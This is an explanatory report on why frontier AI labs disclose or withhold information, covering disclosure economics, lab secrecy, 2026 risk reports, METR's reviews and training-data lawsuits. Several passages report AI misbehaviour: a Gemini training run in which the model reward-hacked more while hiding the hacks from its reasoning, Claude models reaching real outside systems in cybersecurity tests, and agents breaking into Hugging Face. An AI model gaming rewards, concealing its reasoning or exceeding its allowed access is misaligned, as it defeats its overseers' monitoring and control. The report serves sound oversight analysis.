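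The finding about entry seems to conflict with Darrough and Stoughton's theory, in which low entry costs lead to more disclosure. One likely reason is that the theory concerns news about a company's prospects, which investors want to hear, whereas a customer list mostly helps rivals win those customers.

Most of the American frontier labs are in California, where courts have rejected the doctrine and researchers move often between companies. If rivals already learn a lot by hiring one another's staff, a lab there should lose less by publishing than it would elsewhere. The labs are secretive anyway, so either new hires cannot bring everything that matters with them or the labs also fear readers other than their rivals. Trade-secret law can also discourage publication, because a company keeps its protection only if it takes reasonable steps to keep the information secret. Publishing can therefore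 destroy a legal right, as xAI has argued against California's training-data law.

*The effects of proprietary information on corporate disclosure and transparency* (Glaeser, 2018) used companies' annual reports and later lawsuits to measure how much they relied on trade secrets. It also used American states' gradual adoption of a standard trade-secrets law. Companies that came to rely more on secrecy disclosed less proprietary information and volunteered more information of other kinds, but became less transparent overall.

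Two studies of the inevitable disclosure doctrine also found that companies disclosed less of some kinds of information and more of others. *The Effect of Trade Secrets Law on Stock Price Synchronicity* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2020) reports that companies said less about customers and products but increased other voluntary disclosure. *The effect of trade secrets protection on disclosure of forward‐looking financial information* (Li and Li, 2020) found that earnings forecasts became more frequent.

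These results resemble the recent history of frontier labs, which stopped publishing parameter counts while their system cards grew to hundreds of pages. The resemblance doesn't prove that labs publish risk results to make up for secrecy about training, since new capabilities also gave them new risks to report. But a longer system card is not a reliable sign that input disclosure will follow, because the two kinds of disclosure moved in opposite directions in Glaeser's study.

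### A disclosure mandate for restaurants

Los Angeles County began to issue hygiene grade cards to restaurants in January 1998, after a television report showed dirty kitchens. Inspectors gave each restaurant a card with an A, B or C, or with its numerical score if that was below 70. Some cities made restaurants display the card immediately, while others left display voluntary for a time. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used these differences in timing to study 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998.

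Average inspection scores rose from about 75 to 90 over the period, but much of this came from changes in how inspectors marked. One change in July 1997 added about 8 points before any cards existed. After allowing for such changes, Jin and Leslie attribute 4.40 points to mandatory display and 3.25 to voluntary display. They are cautious about treating the similar effects as evidence of unravelling, because restaurants in the voluntary cities may have been preparing for a mandate that most of them soon faced.

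The cards also gave restaurants a financial reason to improve. Before 1998, changes in a restaurant's hygiene score had no detectable effect on its revenue. Under mandatory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by about 0.7% at those with a B and fell by about 1% at those with a C.

Inspectors may have become more lenient once a grade could cost a restaurant money, so higher scores do not prove that kitchens became cleaner. Jin and Leslie therefore relied on hospital records, which showed a 20% fall in admissions for food-related illness. That result is now in serious doubt. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California before the cards were introduced,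 so illness was likely to fall afterwards anyway. The same decline occurred in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, still argued that illness in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the difference between Los Angeles and the rest of southern California was not statistically significant, but suggested that the policy's benefits might have spread there. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, questioned whether grading in one county could have cut illness by 20% across the whole region at once. The critics' explanation is simpler, but it does not show that the cards had no effect on health, because a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that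 better study designs could miss even a substantial effect.

The evidence that the mandate changed scores and customers' choices is much stronger than the evidence that it made people healthier. Even the stronger results came under favourable conditions that AI disclosure mostly lacks. A government inspector collected the information, every card had the same format, and customers saw a single letter at the door. An AI company writes its own system card, chooses many of the tests, and may publish hundreds of pages that few customers will read.

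### Races and openness in AI

The theories so far explain when a company gains by disclosing, but not whether disclosure makes AI development safer. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, addresses part of that question by modeling teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a precaution level from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The probability that the winner's AI does not cause a disaster equals the winner's precaution level.

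In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams race to build AI and choose how many precautions to take. If every team knows the others' capabilities and thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, the leading team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, because a more careful leader would lose to a reckless second team. A lead of 0.3 allows precautions of 0.3 (where 1 would eliminate the risk), which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the teams mind losing only half as much, the same leader can raise its precautions to 0.6. The model found that danger increased as teams learned more about their rivals' capabilities, and even about their own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result.

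This is a narrow argument against disclosure, because the dangerous information in the theory is how capable each team is, which labs already advertise. The theory does not cover teams publishing their safety results or choosing whether to disclose. It also assumes a single winner whose precautions determine the outcome, whereas today several labs release models of similar ability within months of one another.

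Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers different kinds of openness separately. He expected greater openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. Around the arrival of very advanced AI, however, he thought openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities could narrow the gap between the leader and its rivals, leaving the leader less time to spend on safety. Openness about safety measures and goals seemed beneficial in both periods. These are reasoned judgements, not results from a formal theory or an experiment.

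A lab that accepted Bostrom's reasoning would publish its safety methods and guard its training methods, but so would a lab that cared only about profit. This makes it difficult to infer a lab's motives from what it publishes. A better test is whether the lab discloses information that would help rivals very little. For example, the titles of the books in a training dataset would probably help authors and their lawyers more than they would help a competing lab, so neither proprietary cost nor the danger of a race fully explains why labs withhold them.

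### What the theories predict for inputs and risks

The predictions below assume that no law requires disclosure. The last two rows describe what would be safe, because neither theory predicts what companies will choose.

| Theory or evidence | Input disclosure | Risk disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Unravelling | High if buyers care about inputs and can check them | Labs with the best results disclose, and the rest follow |
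| Fixed proprietary cost | Weaker labs stay silent and the strongest disclose | High for results that teach rivals little |
| Cost that rises steeply with the secret's value | Frontier labs stay silent and those in the middle disclose | Withheld mainly where a result would reveal a valuable method |
| Uncertainty about what a company knows | Little effect, since labs know these figures | Labs can omit bad results without anyone knowing they ran the test |
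| Threat of expensive entry | Silence about facts that would make entry look worthwhile | Little effect |
| Laboratory experiment | Silence persists if the public never learns what it hid | Good results appear more often than bad ones |
| Trade-secret studies | Falls as secrets become more valuable | May rise as a substitute |
| Race theory | Secrecy is safer where inputs reveal capability | Secrecy is safer for capability results; no prediction for safeguards |
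| Bostrom on openness | Openness about methods could tighten a race | Openness about safety measures is beneficial |

The steeply rising cost of disclosure best fits the evidence on inputs, and it gives little reason to expect a voluntary recovery while the labs remain close rivals. Some information could still return, because a training method loses value once competitors have matched or replaced it. A lab might then publish the parameter count or data mixture of a model it no longer sells. That would help researchers but would not meet the forecast's test for recovery, which covers only flagship models.

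Theory predicts that labs will keep disclosing information about risks voluntarily but will favour results that make them look careful. The number of pages or published tests is therefore a poor measure of what the public learns. A better measure is whether labs commit to a list of tests before they know the results, because outsiders could then notice a missing result and treat it as bad news.

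## Why companies say they withhold: rivals and security

AI companies usually say they withhold information because rivals would copy their work and because criminals or hostile governments would misuse it. These statements show only what a company is willing to say in public, though they carry more weight when the reason is unflattering. What a company withholds rarely reveals its motive, because hiding a training method keeps it from competitors and hostile governments alike. The most useful evidence therefore concerns facts that would help a rival but not an attacker, because a company that hides those too can't be withholding information only for security.

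### GPT-4 and the "competitive landscape"

In one sentence of its March 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons for withholding the model's size, architecture, hardware, training computation, dataset construction and training method. The sentence doesn't link either reason to a particular item. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, but that he expected it to matter more as models became more capable.

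This is fairly strong evidence about 2023, because competition was the more awkward reason to give for a company that began as a non-profit and had encouraged its researchers to publish. Models have since become far more dangerous, so the security argument is stronger now than it was for GPT-4, which may help explain why the policy has lasted. But when OpenAI adopted the policy, competition mattered more than security, by its chief scientist's account.

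OpenAI also wrote that it planned to share further technical details privately with outside parties, who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. The same document included a long system card about GPT-4's risks, so OpenAI was already reporting on risks in detail while withholding information about inputs.

### What companies hide from rivals

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former research scientists told the newspaper about a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a review process in which researchers often had to persuade several colleagues. One person said the company had blocked work that compared Google's Gemini models unfavorably with OpenAI's GPT-4. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing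 research and put out hundreds of papers a year.

The interviews are good evidence that the rules became stricter, since several people described them, but weaker evidence about any single blocked paper. A six-month delay fits a commercial motive, because a training method loses value as rivals catch up. It could also fit a security motive if it gave someone time to fix a flaw, but the embargo reportedly covered papers because they were strategic, not because they described flaws. Outsiders eventually learn the method when the embargo ends, although by then the company has usually moved on to another model.

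Companies also hide their models' reasoning. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. When OpenAI introduced its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of those steps, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Anthropic and Google at first let users read the full reasoning of some models, but both had switched to summaries for their leading models by mid-2025.

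The commercial reason is to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Written reasoning makes this much easier, because the copy can learn the steps as well as the answers. In early 2025, a team of academic researchers collected a Google model's reasoning on just 1,000 questions and used it to train an open model, s1. On competition mathematics, s1 beat an early version of o1 by up to 27%.

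The labs say rivals are collecting such examples on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to the US Congress that month. Outsiders can't check these figures, and both companies have an interest in tighter controls on Chinese competitors. But the method works, so their fear is reasonable.

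The risk of distillation justifies less secrecy than it might seem to. A company that wants to distil a model needs its outputs, which any customer can buy, and has no use for its parameter count or the cost of its training run. The risk explains why developers hide their models' reasoning and check new accounts strictly, but not why the training sections of system cards are so short. If anything, distillation reduces the value of keeping methods secret, because a rival can copy some of a model's abilities without learning how its developer produced them.

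OpenAI also gave a safety reason for hiding reasoning. It wanted to read a model's unfiltered thoughts for signs of misbehaviour, and it didn't want to train the model to make those thoughts presentable to customers. Google's experience in 2026, described below, supports this concern. However, the concern applies to showing reasoning to customers, not to independent researchers, and OpenAI let METR read full reasoning traces when METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025.

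Meta changed course more than the other companies. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter in favour of open models. He argued that Meta could afford to release its Llama models because selling access to AI was not its business, and that closing models would not keep them from rival states, which were good at stealing them. A year later he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open, citing safety. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, but kept its weights private and said it hoped to open later versions.

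Both motives could explain the change. A more capable model is more dangerous in the wrong hands and also more valuable to its owner. But Meta had already considered theft by foreign states in the 2024 letter and concluded that openness was still the better policy, so it would have to explain what had changed. Its commercial position was different, since Llama 4 had disappointed many developers and the company had spent heavily on a new team. Meanwhile, Meta disclosed more about risk. The Future of Life Institute moved it from sixth to fourth place in July 2026 and credited its safety framework with giving more detail on how it identifies risks. Meta has come to resemble the other American frontier labs, with closed weights and longer safety documents.

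### Late and missing model cards

Some delays in 2025 protected no secret. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, describing the release as experimental. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that the model card followed weeks later. An AI governance expert they consulted called the card "meager" and "worrisome". OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI published Grok 4's model card about six weeks after releasing the model in July.

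A company that publishes a card three weeks late has decided that the contents are safe for rivals and attackers to read. It probably published late because it put releasing the model quickly ahead of finishing the card. This is still an effect of competition, but the remedy is different. A rule requiring a card on the day of release would slow the company somewhat without making it reveal any secrets.

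The campaign group PauseAI argues in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the Gemini release broke promises Google made to governments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Companies that signed those commitments agreed to be open about how they assess and limit severe risks, except where openness would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Companies and governments thus wrote both reasons for secrecy into the agreement and let each company judge when they applied. Neither exception covers a model card that is merely late, but the commitments set no deadline for publishing one.

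### What publication would give away

Companies use "security" to refer to at least three dangers, and each justifies withholding different facts. Someone could steal a model's weights, a rival or a foreign state could use the company's training methods, or an attacker could use a specific finding, such as a flaw in a popular program.

A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can strip out its safeguards. Developers can slow the theft by limiting outgoing traffic from their servers. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, fill 2 terabytes. At 100 megabits per second, copying them takes about 44 hours, which gives staff a chance to notice. Anthropic described limits of this general kind in May 2025, when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4. Disclosing that such limits exist gives a thief little help, but disclosing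 the exact limit and the traffic pattern that sets off an alarm would help much more.

Wan and colleagues scored only public information, so the eight companies that earned the Index's point for theft prevention in 2025 had evidently decided that they could safely describe some of their protections. That weakens any claim that companies must say nothing about their security to stay secure. It doesn't show that more detail would be harmless, because a company could earn the point with a fairly general account.

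Training methods are a harder case. A company can't take back a method it has published, and any developer can then use it, including those that work for hostile governments. But using a frontier method to build a frontier model takes enormous computing power, which few organisations besides the company's commercial rivals have. The security and commercial reasons for withholding therefore apply to nearly the same readers.

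More detailed disclosures help those readers more. A data mixture and a full account of the later stages of training could save another lab months of experiments. From the total computation, the lab could learn roughly how large a run was needed, but not how to carry one out. Concern about revealing methods is therefore a much stronger reason to withhold those details than to withhold the total.

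The case for secrecy is clearest for findings about specific flaws. If a company publishes a flaw before anyone has fixed it, attackers can use it immediately. Security researchers usually tell the software's maintainers first, to give them time to fix the flaw, and publish once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed, often after 90 days.

### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser. It also wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, and some runs cost less than $50.

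Anthropic withheld the details of most of these flaws because maintainers had not yet fixed them. For some, it published cryptographic hashes of its reports. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and attackers can't use it to learn what the document says. When Anthropic later publishes a report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written the same text by April.

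A company can restrict access to a model and still disclose a lot about it. Anthropic published a long system card for a model that most readers could not use, and disclosed more about the model's hacking ability than companies normally disclose about their products. It had a commercial reason to do so, since the announcement was also an advertisement, but it could hardly have explained the restriction without describing the danger that prompted it.

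In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the general public. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered a suspension on national-security grounds. The order shows that the government also took the danger seriously, so Anthropic was not simply inventing a risk to make its product sound powerful. But the order concerned who could use the model. It is not a reason to withhold Mythos's parameter count or a description of its training data, since neither would help someone who lacks the weights break into a computer.

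### Risk reporting grew in 2026

In 2026, companies published embarrassing results in their risk reports, including some that outsiders were unlikely to discover. This suggests that companies are not becoming more secretive about everything.

Google provided one in October with the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one small training run, a penalty for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without really doing it, had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning over the run, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

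If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them without mentioning them in its reasoning, then it took about 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. This assumes that the signs in its solutions fairly measure how often it cheated. Anyone reading only its reasoning would have seen shortcuts fall from 89 to about 80 and concluded that its behaviour had improved. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

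Google's disclosure helps rivals by warning them against a mistake they might otherwise make. A company that cared only about its competitive position might have kept the finding private. Still, Google gave up fairly little by sharing it. The run was not part of any production model, and the result supports Google's existing policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, with separate sections on outside testing for several of these. That is a large change from the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro eighteen months earlier.

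In August, before Astra was released, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It also discussed a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposed requiring labs to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

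In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out its precautions for research, internal use and public release. It says that OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and that a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI evidently thought it safe to publish these security measures. They describe how OpenAI intends its controls to work, but only incident reports and outside tests can show whether the controls work as intended.

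According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI decided to publish how its perplexity scores have changed over time, although labs usually guard this kind of information. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Rivals could use the scores to judge how fast OpenAI is improving, but they could not tell how efficiently it trains its models without the matching figures for computation. OpenAI says it wants a shared measure for deciding when labs should meet stricter safety conditions, and the measure would bind its competitors too.

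Anthropic began its series of risk reports with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which it described as practice for possible future obligations under its own rules. It published the report with an independent review by METR. The August 2026 edition was 186 pages long and covered February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings, though neither went above "low". One of the increases followed Anthropic's discovery of an eleven-month gap in the automatic screening of conversations for chemical and biological dangers.

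Another Mowshowitz commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), lists further admissions. Anthropic had repeatedly exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure, trained directly on misaligned behaviour in a production run, and let unmonitored agents reach sensitive resources. It also revealed that it was using an unreleased model, "Model 2", which it described as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports but concluded that Anthropic was revealing a lot that it did not have to.

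Preparing records for outside review can also reveal facts that a company has missed. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff preparing transcripts for METR found a fourth incident in a set that the first scan had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

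The law requires some of this reporting. OpenAI, for example, published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Companies may also volunteer information to influence later rules. But legal duties explain only part of the growth in reporting, because no law yet requires a lab to describe a failed training run in as much detail as Google did.

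### What METR read and the public could not

METR's reviews of Anthropic offer a rare chance to compare a public report with its private version. The August report has a section on the scope of its redactions, but readers can't judge from a company's own description how much the missing passages matter. For that, they need an assessment from an outsider who has seen both versions.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. This was their best guess, based mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would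 detect a higher risk.

The private version also contained examples missing from the public one, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may plausibly have withheld them for security, because describing what a monitor missed could help a person or model evade it. But the omission also made Anthropic look more careful than it was. The company could have avoided this without revealing any of the examples by stating in the public version that the withheld cases weakened its argument.

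The conditions of METR's review limit what it can prove. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any passage. It redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. The reviewers also relied solely on the internal report, so they could assess Anthropic's argument but not inspect its systems.

METR had much better access for a second project. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August to the end of October 2026, conducted about fifteen interviews and read internal data. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This time Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving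 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason fits both motives, competition and security, as Sam McCandlish, a founder who oversees the company's safety framework, confirmed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that McCandlish called the details commercially sensitive and said they could show other labs how to go faster. McCandlish also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

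One difference between the public and private versions is harder to justify on either ground. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. It considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

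The difference matters because faster research was a warning sign in Anthropic's rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Knowing the figure of 1.97 would not help a rival build anything, and it would help an attacker even less. Anthropic let METR publish the figure in November, which counts in its favour, but for three months the public had only the more reassuring wording.

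Anthropic also cancelled part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. A rival could learn something about Anthropic's priorities from that split, but it would be of almost no use to an attacker.

METR was at least able to report that important evidence was missing. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, similarly states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers can use such a statement to judge when to be suspicious, which they can't do when a company says nothing. But the arrangement depends on evaluators being willing to annoy the companies that give them access, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access later if it criticises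 redactions.

### What a company concerned only with security would publish

A company motivated only by security would withhold what helps attackers and publish the rest, even if it helped competitors. The table applies this test to facts about frontier models. The two middle columns are judgements about what a well-informed reader could do with each fact, and the last column describes what Anthropic, Google and OpenAI generally do.

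| Information | Use to an attacker | Use to a rival lab | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfixed software flaws that a model has found | Very high | Low | Usually after a fix |
| Detailed training recipe | Low without huge computing power | Very high | No |
| Total training computation | Almost none | Moderate | No |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | None | Very low | No |
| Split of computing power between safety and other work | Almost none | Low to moderate | No |
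| Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | Some | Moderate | Yes |

Security concerns explain the first row well. They may also explain the second, where a lab's commercial rivals and the states it fears would use the same information. They don't explain the next three. In the last row, companies publish results that a company focused strictly on security might withhold, since criminals can learn from them which models are worth misusing.

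Training computation is the best test of whether companies withhold information for commercial reasons. Disclosing it would help rivals judge a lab's efficiency, which would do the lab some commercial harm, though probably less than disclosing a training recipe would. Companies could reduce that harm by waiting to publish. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025 without publishing the model's parameter count or training computation. By then many developers offered models at least as good, so a company concerned about security would have had little reason to keep withholding those numbers.

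Withholding the overlap figure is stranger, because rivals would gain so little from it. A percentage for each test, as OpenAI calculated for GPT-3, would reveal neither the training data nor the method. The simplest explanation is that a high figure would make a model's test scores less impressive. Calculating it also takes some work, but very little compared with training the model.

Security gives companies a better reason to withhold an exact list of the websites they train on. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers showed how an attacker could plant harmful material in a training dataset by buying expired web addresses listed in it. They estimated that $60 could have bought control of 0.01% of some large image datasets. A company could avoid this danger by instead publishing broad categories of data, each category's share of the mixture, and the names of the large collections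 it had licensed. A security-minded company would probably publish these details, but frontier labs mostly don't.

Open-weight developers offer another way to test the security explanation, because they can't be worried about someone stealing weights that they give away. A developer that put security first would worry much more about releasing the weights than about describing the data, since anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model. Yet DeepSeek and Alibaba release their weights and say little about their training data, as Meta did with Llama 4. Competition may explain part of this, since a good data mixture is valuable. But a list of sources could also give copyright owners evidence to take to court if a company had used their work.

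## What training-data lawsuits do to disclosure

Meta gave copyright owners that kind of evidence in February 2023, in the paper that introduced its first LLaMA model. *LLaMA* (2023) listed the sources of the training data and each one's share of the mixture. Books made up 4.5%, some from Project Gutenberg, whose books are out of copyright, and the rest from "the Books3 section of ThePile", a public dataset. *Dolma* (2024), a paper about an open training dataset, summarises the other details in Meta's paper, including the dates of the Wikipedia copies and the licences of the code. No leading American lab now publishes that much about its flagship model.

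### From a research paper to a complaint

Lawyers could trace Books3 through public documents. EleutherAI, the research group that assembled The Pile, explained in 2020 that Books3 came from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. The person who made Books3 said it contained all of Bibliotik, or 196,640 books. Anyone could download and search the dataset.

The authors Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden found their own books in Books3 and sued Meta in July 2023. Their *Complaint* (2023) argues that Meta trained LLaMA on Books3, which contains their books, and so copied those books without permission. They attached a list of their titles and, citing a line in a research paper, described Books3 as part of "the dataset that Meta has admitted to using".

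Eleven days later Meta released Llama 2. Meta's paper gave the amount of training data, 2 trillion tokens, but described the sources only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". Meta said the mix excluded data from its own products, and named no book collection. *Kadrey v. Meta* itself probably didn't cause the change, because Meta could hardly have rewritten its policy in eleven days. But artists and Getty Images had sued the makers of image generators in January, and authors had sued OpenAI in June, so Meta had reason to expect a lawsuit. It also had a commercial reason to say less, because it was about to offer Llama 2 for business use.

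Internal documents from the case are better evidence of motive. TechCrunch reported in February 2025 on an email in which a Meta manager discussed training on Library Genesis (LibGen), a "shadow library" that offers free copies of books regardless of copyright. The manager's suggestions for reducing the risk included not disclosing that Meta had used LibGen. The email is very direct evidence, but it concerns one pirated source, not training data in general.

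Plaintiffs can also use vague descriptions in a complaint. The GPT-3 paper didn't name its two book collections, but it gave their sizes in tokens. Writers who sued OpenAI in June 2023 estimated from those figures that the larger one held about 294,000 titles, and argued that only a shadow library could have supplied so many. The New York Times, which sued OpenAI that December, cited OpenAI's own list of the most common websites in an older dataset, where its site had 333,160 entries. Authors later sued Nvidia and Apple over smaller models after the companies named datasets that included Books3. A cautious lawyer could conclude from these cases that a company should withhold the size of each source as well as its name.

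### Bartz v. Anthropic and the price of a pirated book

The authors who sued Anthropic in August 2024, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, also began with Anthropic's acknowledged use of The Pile. Through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence, they learned of two downloads that Anthropic had not made public: at least 5 million books from LibGen in 2021 and 2 million from another pirate collection in 2022.

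In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use, which in American law permits some copying without the owner's consent. But he also found that Anthropic had broken the law by keeping the pirated copies in a "central library" that it would not necessarily use for training. A trial on damages was due that December. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) puts the potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic settled, and the court gave final approval in July 2026.

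The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), and owners had claimed about 91% of them. The seven million files yielded far fewer eligible books because many were duplicates or lacked a timely US copyright registration. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the top figure reserved for wilful infringement. For 482,000 books, that would be about $360 million to $72 billion, so Anthropic paid roughly four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum.

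The settlement administrator had to publish a searchable list of the books to pay the right people. An author can look up a title and learn whether Anthropic downloaded it, which is more than any lab has disclosed voluntarily. But the list doesn't show which books Anthropic trained on, and it leaves out the millions of files that didn't qualify. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not to describe the training data of any future model.

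### The main cases in late 2026

| Case | Latest major ruling | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | June 2025 | Training on 13 authors' books was fair use |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | July 2026 | Final approval of the settlement; the 2025 ruling had found training fair and the pirated library unlawful |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | September 2026 | Training a rival legal search engine was not fair use |
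| *New York Times v. OpenAI* | None yet on fair use | Both sides await a decision |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (UK) | November 2025 | An image model that stores no copies is not itself an infringing copy |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Germany) | November 2025 | A model that has memorised song lyrics contains unlawful copies |

Meta's victory was narrow. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks these cases, notes that the authors suing Meta offered no evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books. Judge Vince Chhabria made clear that other authors with better evidence might win. The authors have asked permission to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Their claim that Meta shared pirated books with others while downloading them is still before Chhabria.

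*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* produced the first US appeals court ruling on AI training. Ross had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of court opinions to train a competing search engine. The ruling may not carry over to chatbots because Ross's product did not generate new content, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), which speaks for the copyright industry, argues that it will. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the summaries should not have had copyright protection. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, which suggests that it didn't mean to settle the larger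 question.

*New York Times v. OpenAI* could do more to settle it. The Times and other news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If every work qualified for its own award, the legal minimum would total $8.1 billion. The US government has filed in support of OpenAI's fair-use defence. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. A decision along those lines would leave OpenAI liable for some of what ChatGPT does, but naming its training data would carry much less legal risk.

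The European cases are about disclosure as much as copyright. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, did better by showing that simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of nine songs. Secrecy about training data therefore does little to protect a company whose model reproduces protected text, but it still protects companies against claims from most authors, because most works leave no such trace in the outputs.

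### What discovery has revealed

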